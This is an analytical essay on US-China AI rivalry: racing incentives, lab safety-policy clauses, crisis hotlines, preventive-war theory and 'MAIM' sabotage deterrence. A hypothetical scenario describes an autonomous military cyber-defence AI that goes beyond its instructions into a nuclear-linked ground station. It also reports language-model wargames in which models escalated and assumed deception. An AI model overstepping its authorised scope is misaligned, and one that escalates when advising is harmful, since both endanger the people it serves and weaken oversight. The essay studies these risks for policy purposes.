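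The risk that safety methods will encourage recklessness complicates the case for sharing them between the United States and China. It is better to share a method that makes every system safer than one that only makes a reckless option tolerable. This is not a reason for laboratories to stop safety research, which can backfire only if fear of an accident is already holding them back. A laboratory that is already releasing its strongest models as fast as it can has little caution left to abandon.

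Stafford and colleagues find that a follower waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. A hostile follower that is fairly close cuts corners, because gambling gives it a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, the shared risk unexpectedly falls, because it can compete with a technology it understands better. Armstrong and colleagues find the reverse when capabilities are public, with the leader taking less care the closer its rival is. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let states learn over time, so a state that has drawn level can gain by waiting.

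China is three to nine months behind on public AI models, which could make it the capable and frustrated follower in this scenario. That would be worrying if hostility is high. But officials cannot use a theoretical model of this kind to decide whether to widen the gap or let it close, because the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured, and two reasonable sets of assumptions lead to opposite conclusions.

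### Signs of the effect in practice

Most of the public evidence that competition reduces care with AI consists of statements by people with an interest in the outcome. When President Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said that he did not want to put America's lead at risk and was therefore wary of further guardrails, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That month he also declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A leader who believes this expects a rival's victory to be very harmful, which counts as high enmity in the models. In all three models, more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

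Trump's statement is good evidence that the race provides a reason to hold back on regulation. It is weaker evidence that the race causes the reluctance to regulate, since a president who dislikes regulation might have cited China anyway.

Politicians from both American parties make this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investment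 firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website that carried this warning.

Some laboratories state in their safety policies how a rival's behaviour could change the rules they follow. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Similarly, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may change.

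Such a clause amounts to the stag hunt strategy of taking care as long as the others do. It is more honest than a promise that the company would abandon under pressure. But one careless laboratory could lead several others to loosen their rules, particularly if they misjudge its safeguards. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but the company itself judges whether it has met them. Neither clause mentions China, and a release by an American competitor could also trigger either one.

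### Whose race it is

Companies can race even when their governments do not. The Uber engineers in Tse's example were worried about how they would look beside other makers of self-driving cars, and a treaty with China would not have changed that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and would still do so without any Chinese rivals. In the no-information case of *Racing to the Precipice*, with µ and e at 1, removing one of five teams lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. But in the model every pair of teams has the same enmity, while American companies probably fear a Chinese victory more than one another's.

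A government can regulate an AI race inside its own borders. The US government could require the same tests of every American laboratory, so none would lose ground to another by complying. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder between sovereign states. Fear of China can therefore add to the risk even if China is not racing, by leading Congress not to regulate a domestic race that it could otherwise slow.

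Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks something like this has happened. In a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, that China's leaders have not made artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) a national priority, and that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt it is close. They say American companies are mainly racing each other while using China as the justification.

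Chinese policy documents largely support the view that the Chinese state is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which falls well short of a call to mobilise. A serious state project would require the government to pool the country's computing power, which it has not done. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

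On the story's origin, Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so it is not an independent check on the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the two countries are in a race to AGI. They later wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall.

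Others think there is a race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are each more afraid of the other getting it first. This would accurately describe the prisoner's dilemma if Beijing held these beliefs, but the Chinese plans give little sign that it does.

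A better objection is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. These companies' smaller budgets partly reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. American laboratories also feel pressure when their Chinese rivals are close to them in capability, whatever the Chinese government intends. A model built to run factories and offices can be nearly as capable as one built in pursuit of AGI, and can worry a competitor nearly as much.

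Public documents are also limited as evidence because they would not reveal a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". The article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke predates the latest five-year plan, and Beijing's priorities could change faster than its planning documents. Rendall and colleagues note that the American government is not consistently racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

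The evidence fits a commercial race that includes Chinese companies better than a race to AGI between two states. But a race between states could still begin, because each government acts on what it believes about the other. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, questions the picture of a zero-sum arms race between two superpowers. There is already a small sign that this picture affects debate in China. During a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference complained that this opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

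## How an AI accident could be mistaken for an attack

An army that rushes an AI system into service because it fears falling behind is more likely to have an accident with it. If the system malfunctions inside a rival's military network, the rival has to work out whether anyone intended it. US and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

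A misread accident could start a war even if people made every decision about nuclear weapons, as they do in the scenario below. Public discussion usually starts instead with a machine that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found this relatively easy to disavow, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, probably correctly, that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, would refuse to hand such a decision to anyone or anything else.

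### One scenario, step by step

This hypothetical scenario combines dangers described by two of those experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. During a week of tension over Taiwan, the American military uses an autonomous AI system to defend its networks. The system's instructions allow it to block intruders and disable the computers they work from.

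1. *The system goes beyond its instructions.* It traces an intruder to a computer in China, disables that computer, and follows the connection into a satellite ground station that its commanders never meant it to touch. A shared rule against unsupervised attacks on nuclear command could help here, but only if it had led engineers to build in a barrier, since a faulty system can break a rule as easily as an order. A Chinese warning about a similar failure a month earlier might have kept the system out of service altogether.
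2. *The other side sees an intrusion.* The ground station carries messages for missile units, some of them nuclear. Chinese operators find hostile code and cannot tell whether its purpose is to spy, to cut the link or to prepare for a strike. An immediate American warning that described the code would give them something to check. But the Americans must first notice what their system has done.
3. *Leaders have minutes to judge intent.* China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders are mainly asking whether they are about to lose the ability to retaliate. A working line is worth most at this point, because only the Americans know what they ordered. The time pressure depends on that fear, though. Leaders who are confident that enough of their missiles and communications would survive can afford to wait, with or without a call.
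4. *They respond.* They probably do not launch anything. They send mobile missiles out of their bases, and an automated Chinese system disables the American network that the code came from. A rule that a person must approve every such counterattack would slow the exchange to a speed people can follow. A line would let China explain that it moved the missiles as a precaution.

The United States now sees missiles moving and a network failing, and may still not know about its own system's intrusion. It has to guess at China's intent, just as China had to guess at America's, so each response can provoke another even if nobody wants a war. Someone could also stop the escalation at almost any point. Nobody knows how often it would continue unchecked. That would probably be rare, but the result could be nuclear war.

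### Why AI makes intent harder to judge

Cyberattacks near nuclear forces were a problem before anyone automated them. Jiang (2026) writes that Chinese strategists expect the difficulty of attributing cyberattacks to cause miscalculation and escalation in a crisis. Participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue called for attention to these combined cyber and nuclear risks, but neither their warning nor their advice became part of the two governments' policies.

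With automation, one country's defensive AI might react to suspicious activity, and the other country's AI might respond before anyone had understood the first event. This danger grows as armed forces deploy such systems, not as companies announce new models. Perry World House argues that the pace of change in AI matters less than the slow pace at which militaries can absorb it.

Autonomous systems also make attribution harder, because investigators may correctly trace an intrusion to the American military and still be wrong about intent. The system may have malfunctioned, exceeded its orders or fallen under the control of a third party. If the system's behaviour is opaque, even its owner cannot quickly explain it. In the first hour, an innocent government may only be able to say that it is still investigating, which a guilty government could also say.

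When nuclear and conventional forces are mixed, an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), surveys where the three countries may be using AI in or near their nuclear forces. Its list for China includes radars, early warning platforms, bombers and the CJ-10, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Its list for the United States includes the maintenance and planning of B-52 bombers, and diagnostics for the nuclear command system. The survey relies heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports because official documents contain little information, especially in China and India. It is therefore better evidence of where AI may be present than of how much anyone depends on it.

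According to Saalman, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to nuclear launch units. But data from early warning radars and satellites reportedly pass through joint theatre command posts, which also serve conventional forces. An American system that disrupted such a post during a conventional fight could blind part of China's nuclear early warning without anyone in Washington having considered that risk.

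Some Chinese experts expect AI to make such mistakes less likely. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University which argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when they cannot guess each other's intentions. The report also argued that instability caused by AI has technical remedies, such as missile silos that can withstand a first strike. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University expected more reliable early warning to reduce misjudgement. This seems right about physical events, since a good sensor can show that no missiles are in the air, but it is less convincing about stray code, because no sensor can detect whether somebody ordered it.

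### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

Sisson and Jiang published their recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* about two weeks before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened since 2019. Reuters reported four main proposals:

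- Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants explicit red lines that forbid AI to decide independently on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, with protection for energy, finance and healthcare too.
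- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.
- Jiang's last proposal is a dedicated military hotline, over which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Sisson's rule would still permit a person to order a cyberattack on nuclear command, so Chinese operators who found an intrusion there could not conclude that it was an accident. They also could not tell from the code who had approved it.

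Governments may disagree about what counts as human control. Suppose a commander approves a defensive system in January, and it disables a foreign network in July. One government could call that human control because a person authorised the system, while another could insist that a person approve the particular attack. Saalman reports that the United States requires "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, and that China's meaning of "human control" is unclear. A bomber or missile that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads falls under both American standards. Even the broad principle of human control is not universal. According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they will keep human control over decisions on nuclear use.

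A government may also want to leave the definition vague, because promising that a person can always call off its threats could make them less believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they leave people less control.

Neither government has endorsed the proposals. Perry World House nevertheless suggests that agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either one separately. One reason, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS, is that measures to prevent accidents need not put unrealistic limits on military innovation. This is clearer for the hotline than for the red lines, which might require an army to slow down automated cyber defences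 it depends on.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have several hotlines. They announced a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008, extended it to video in 2015 and set up another for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) records what happened when Washington tried to reach Beijing in a crisis.

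| Year | Crisis | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft accidentally bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The ship acknowledges US radio messages, then ignores them |
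| 2020 | Beijing fears US military action before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reaches his Chinese counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refuses Austin's call |

The closest parallel to this scenario is the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an accident that looked like an attack and that President Clinton was unable to explain to President Jiang Zemin for days.

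The equipment works, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Fortune (2023), in its report on the balloon call, that the two countries see such communication in fundamentally different ways. Freeman and McFarland attribute part of the difference to how the Chinese system is organised. Information flows down more easily than up, officials below the top have little authority to make decisions, and a junior officer who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Victor Cha, a scholar quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, adds that no Chinese officer wants to carry bad news upwards.

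Beijing also has strategic reasons not to answer a crisis hotline. Many Chinese officials and experts believe that a hotline makes American operations near China feel safer and so encourages them. China's defence ministry made a similar argument in 2021, when it objected to American talk of a hotline during a military build-up in Asia (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see crises partly as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which a quick reassuring call would waste.

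The one clear success came in 2020, when China feared an imminent attack and welcomed information. This suggests that a line might work if an American system strayed into Chinese nuclear command, because China would again be afraid and have a strong motive to answer. If a Chinese system strayed into an American network, a Chinese officer would have to volunteer embarrassing news within minutes, which Freeman and McFarland's account gives the least reason to expect. The 2020 call also had help from unofficial contacts, who had already told the Pentagon about China's worries.

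A text line might avoid some of this. Christian Ruhl, who proposed a line for AI accidents in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), suggests a system that can acknowledge a message without a formal reply. Freeman and McFarland favour the idea because a lower-level official could confirm receipt without committing the leadership to anything. The Americans would then know that their explanation had arrived, but not whether anyone believed it. The first US-Soviet hotline also carried text, partly to give each side time to read and think.

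### What a message would have to prove

Leaders are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack if they already expect one. To use invented numbers, suppose that at the height of a crisis Chinese leaders see a 5% chance on a given day of a deliberate American attack on their command network, and a 1% chance of an accident that looks identical. If they find an intrusion, the odds are five to one that it is an attack, or 83%. In a quiet month they might put the chance of a deliberate attack at only 0.1%. If the chance of an accident is still 1%, the probability that the same intrusion is an attack falls to 9%. Better relations in general can therefore do more to prevent a misreading than any particular measure.

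Suppose Washington calls during the crisis to say that it was an accident. After a real accident, a government would manage to call in time in 90% of cases, and an attacker would make the same call as a trick in 30%. The call is three times as likely after an accident, so the probability of an attack falls from 83% to 63%, which may not be enough to calm anyone. But if Washington also sends technical details that let Chinese operators shut the program down, which an attacker might do in only 3% of cases, the probability falls to 14%.

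If no call comes, the probability of an attack rises to 97% on the same assumptions, because the Chinese leaders expect an innocent government to call. They would learn very little from silence if the line had a reputation for never working. A partly reliable line can therefore be dangerous when it fails.

Sisson's rule would also make any remaining accident harder to explain. If it cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%, there would be far fewer false alarms, but Chinese leaders who found an intrusion during a crisis would think it 98% likely to be deliberate. The rule would still be worth having, since it would prevent nine accidents out of ten, but it would give the two countries more reason to prepare an explanation that the other side can check.

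### Lonergan and the case for a habit of talking

The new US-China incident channel has no enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026) accepts this in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and thinks the channel should be judged as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. It restrains neither country's AI development and leaves the balance of power unchanged. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War.

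This is a good answer to the complaint that the channel has no means of enforcement. After a real accident, both governments want the truth to get through, so neither has to force the other to keep a promise. But even with Lonergan's distinction, they still need some way to check messages, because a message that an attacker could easily fake will not reassure a frightened government.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, puts more weight on what happens before a crisis. After a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". In Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing*, two former US national security officials describe quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested ideas and built relationships. They call such work the foundation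 of serious dialogue.

Godek and Elmgren give a more detailed design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a standing body through which the two countries would define AI incidents, routinely exchange information, set procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue from precedent that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in the talks.

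Freeman and McFarland's record is less encouraging, because China often suspends military contacts in a crisis and resumes them later. The two accounts are still compatible if most of the preparation happens in calm periods. Chinese leaders could decide in advance which facts a duty officer may send after an AI accident. The officer would then be following orders rather than acting on their own initiative, and would not have to wait days for permission.

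### Crises played by machines and by people

Researchers have begun to simulate crises with language models, partly because defence ministries are exploring AI as an adviser. Payne's experiment is the most relevant because it included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

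On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both models moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. It told only the affected model that this was an accident, so the opponent, like the Chinese operators in the scenario, could not be sure whether the action was deliberate.

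No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks occurred, though rarely. One model wrote that its opponent's mismatched signals suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control—we should assume the former". An accident produces the same kind of mismatch between words and actions. The damage would tend to last, because the game's memory rules discarded most old events but kept any case in which an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intention.

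Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a great deal. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. So a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. But the deadlines were for winning the game, and did not test how a model interprets an alarm when it has only minutes to do so. Some comparisons also rest on very few games. Claude and GPT-5.2 played three games without a deadline, all won by Claude, and three with one, all won by GPT-5.2.

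Earlier experiments had similar results. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional 2026 crisis over Taiwan that began with American missile deliveries and Chinese air incursions. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and could not represent real differences between opponents.

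These experiments are evidence about the advice that leaders might get from such models, but they don't give a probability of war. Newer models may also give different advice. The models tested had nothing real to lose, and Payne's games all ended with a winner, which may have rewarded aggression. His games also included no officers who had to decide whether to alert a general.

People also misread each other when no AI is involved. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans believed their moves showed restraint, but the Chinese players saw them as preparations for combat. A single exercise cannot show how common such errors are. In the accident scenario, though, Chinese leaders might already have misunderstood American military moves when they had to interpret an unexplained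 intrusion.

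## How fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead to an attack

A government might deliberately start a war over AI, without any accident or misreading, because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. Such attacks are harder to explain than they seem, because war destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a deal that leaves each of them better off than fighting.

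In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why two powers may fail to make a deal that would avoid war. A rising power can offer generous terms today, but no court or police force can hold it to them once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining power knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining power may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. This can happen even when the two sides understand each other perfectly, so a hotline would not help.

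Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

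### When attacking is better than waiting

Suppose two countries are in dispute over something that yields benefits every year to whoever controls it. One country is declining, with a chance p of winning a war this year and a lower chance q from next year on. A war would cause it losses of c, measured as a share of the total value of everything in dispute. It gives next year's benefits a weight of d relative to this year's.

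If it attacks now, it can expect a share p of the stakes, minus the cost c. If it waits, the best the rising country can do is to concede everything this year. From next year the rising country will concede only enough to make war not worthwhile, which is q − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − d) + d(q − c). Attacking is better if p − c is greater than that, which rearranges to:

**d(p − q) > (1 − d)(1 − p + c)**

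With d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.06. If the declining country's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.27 and the country attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.045 and the country does not attack. The threshold is about 0.53, so in this example a loss of about seven percentage points is enough to lead to war.

The model assumes that both countries agree on the odds, that the decline is certain, that the winner keeps everything forever, and that each country acts as a single decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome. The formula holds as long as q is at least c. If q is smaller, the rising country can take everything without provoking a war, so the declining one attacks now only if p − c is greater than 1 − d. In this example, therefore, even the steepest decline doesn't justify a war that costs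 more than half of what is in dispute.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.3 came in ten equal yearly steps, each step would add only 0.027 to the left-hand side, and the rising country could offset that with concessions. Powell (2006) showed that Fearon's commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

A rising country can also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. The AI equivalent might be sharing access to the strongest models, or slowing down until the rival catches up.

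### Whether AI could shift power that far

China's best public models are only months behind America's, and a gap of that size shifts little power if progress stays steady. The gap could matter a great deal if AI systems began to do AI research without human help and made years of progress in months. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible path to dominance. The only country with superintelligence might then quickly invent weapons that no other country could match. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, puts the chance of such a decisive advantage at more than 50%. It adds that such a country could break any earlier promise without fear of punishment, which makes the commitment problem unusually severe.

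Fearon himself doubts that AI could shift power so far. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade or coerce a nuclear-armed country. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it enabled a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

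Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. In the formula, nuclear weapons keep q from falling very far and raise c too high for a preventive war to make sense.

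This is a strong argument about what AI could actually do, but leaders act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than the facts. A government that wrongly expects its chances to fall to 0.3 has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Fearon also accepts that AI could temporarily weaken a country's existing nuclear forces, and that rushing to repair them would create further dangers.

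### Whether the rival would see it coming

Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if AI progress is too fast, China may notice too late for a preventive attack, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. China would have both a reason to attack and time to do it only if the United States pulled ahead over months or a few years. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know what an American laboratory is doing and still misjudge what it will lead to.

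Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what is running inside it. The United States has already misjudged China in this way. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025). The surprise came partly from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

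More information would not always calm a rival, since an accurate report could reveal a breakthrough it had not suspected. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to a breakthrough, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage in effect disagrees, seeing speed itself as the problem because it leads people to cut corners.

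The country that is ahead might also attack, not just the one that is behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. A country that expected its lead to be temporary might have such a motive. American analysts have already discussed striking Chinese data centres before China reaches AGI.

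### Where Taiwan comes in

China and the United States could fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. China claims Taiwan, and the United States deliberately leaves it uncertain whether it would defend the island. But Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so control of it could affect how strong each side becomes later.

Fearon's 1995 article argues that a small concession of territory can be unacceptable if it makes the next demand harder to resist. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more. For Washington, Taiwan's chip plants could make any compromise over the island look like such a concession.

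Capturing the plants would probably not give China an equivalent supply of chips, because production depends on Dutch machines and Japanese materials. Stopping production would be easier, and it would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, since export controls already keep most of the newest chips from China. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a blockade would be a poor way to stop a breakthrough that was only weeks away.

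Fearon thinks better targeting with AI might also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will help defenders more in the end. Delaney notes that once China and the United States were already at war over Taiwan, an attack on data centres in America would seem much less outlandish. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States in March 2026.

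A conflict over Taiwan seems the most plausible route to a preventive war, because neither side would have to believe in superintelligence. One side would only need to have an existing reason to fight and to think that AI will make waiting more damaging.

### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to create stability. If each country can sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, neither will gain much by racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

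The sabotage would start with covert interference, such as degrading a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally broader hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out these steps in advance, discuss which projects would trigger them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They hope inspections will eventually replace much of the spying.

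Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. It is therefore a form of preventive attack that harms the attacker less than war would. Fearon's condition suggests a drawback. If the losses from attacking in the earlier example fall from 0.2 to zero, the country whose chances will slip only from 0.6 to 0.55 also attacks (0.045 against 0.04). Sabotage could thus mean more frequent attacks, each less destructive than a war. The comparison is imperfect, because sabotage usually delays the rival and does not settle the dispute for good.

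Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with China as the side that is behind, and gives a personal estimate of how likely each step is if the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would fear retaliation |
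| The United States backs down | 60% | Leaders might see this as weakness, or the projects might survive |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI down as the paper predicts. They also imply a 17% chance, which Delaney does not state, that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This is not the chance of a war, since the United States might repair the damage and carry on. But if the estimates are roughly right, this dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the stable one.

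### What the critics object to

Arnold argues that each country would have to judge the other's progress from its computing power, chips and data centres, which are poor guides. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, it might sabotage a harmless project. If it missed a new algorithm, it might not act at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposal at least includes measures to improve it. They say the threat of sabotage gives a rival a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a working threat to get the inspections.

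AI research becomes automated gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable line, and that most projections put superintelligence months or years after it. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. This is a fair point, but a country knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a laboratory may not know that its next model will automate research. MIRI points out that developers often cannot predict a model's abilities, which may also grow after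 training.

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore think that China could be deterred from carrying out its own threat. Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a form of self-defence against a rival's bid for total power, and think that a clear ladder of escalation would give both sides chances to stop. That depends on the country under attack also seeing the sabotage as self-defence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if laboratories became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to threaten them.

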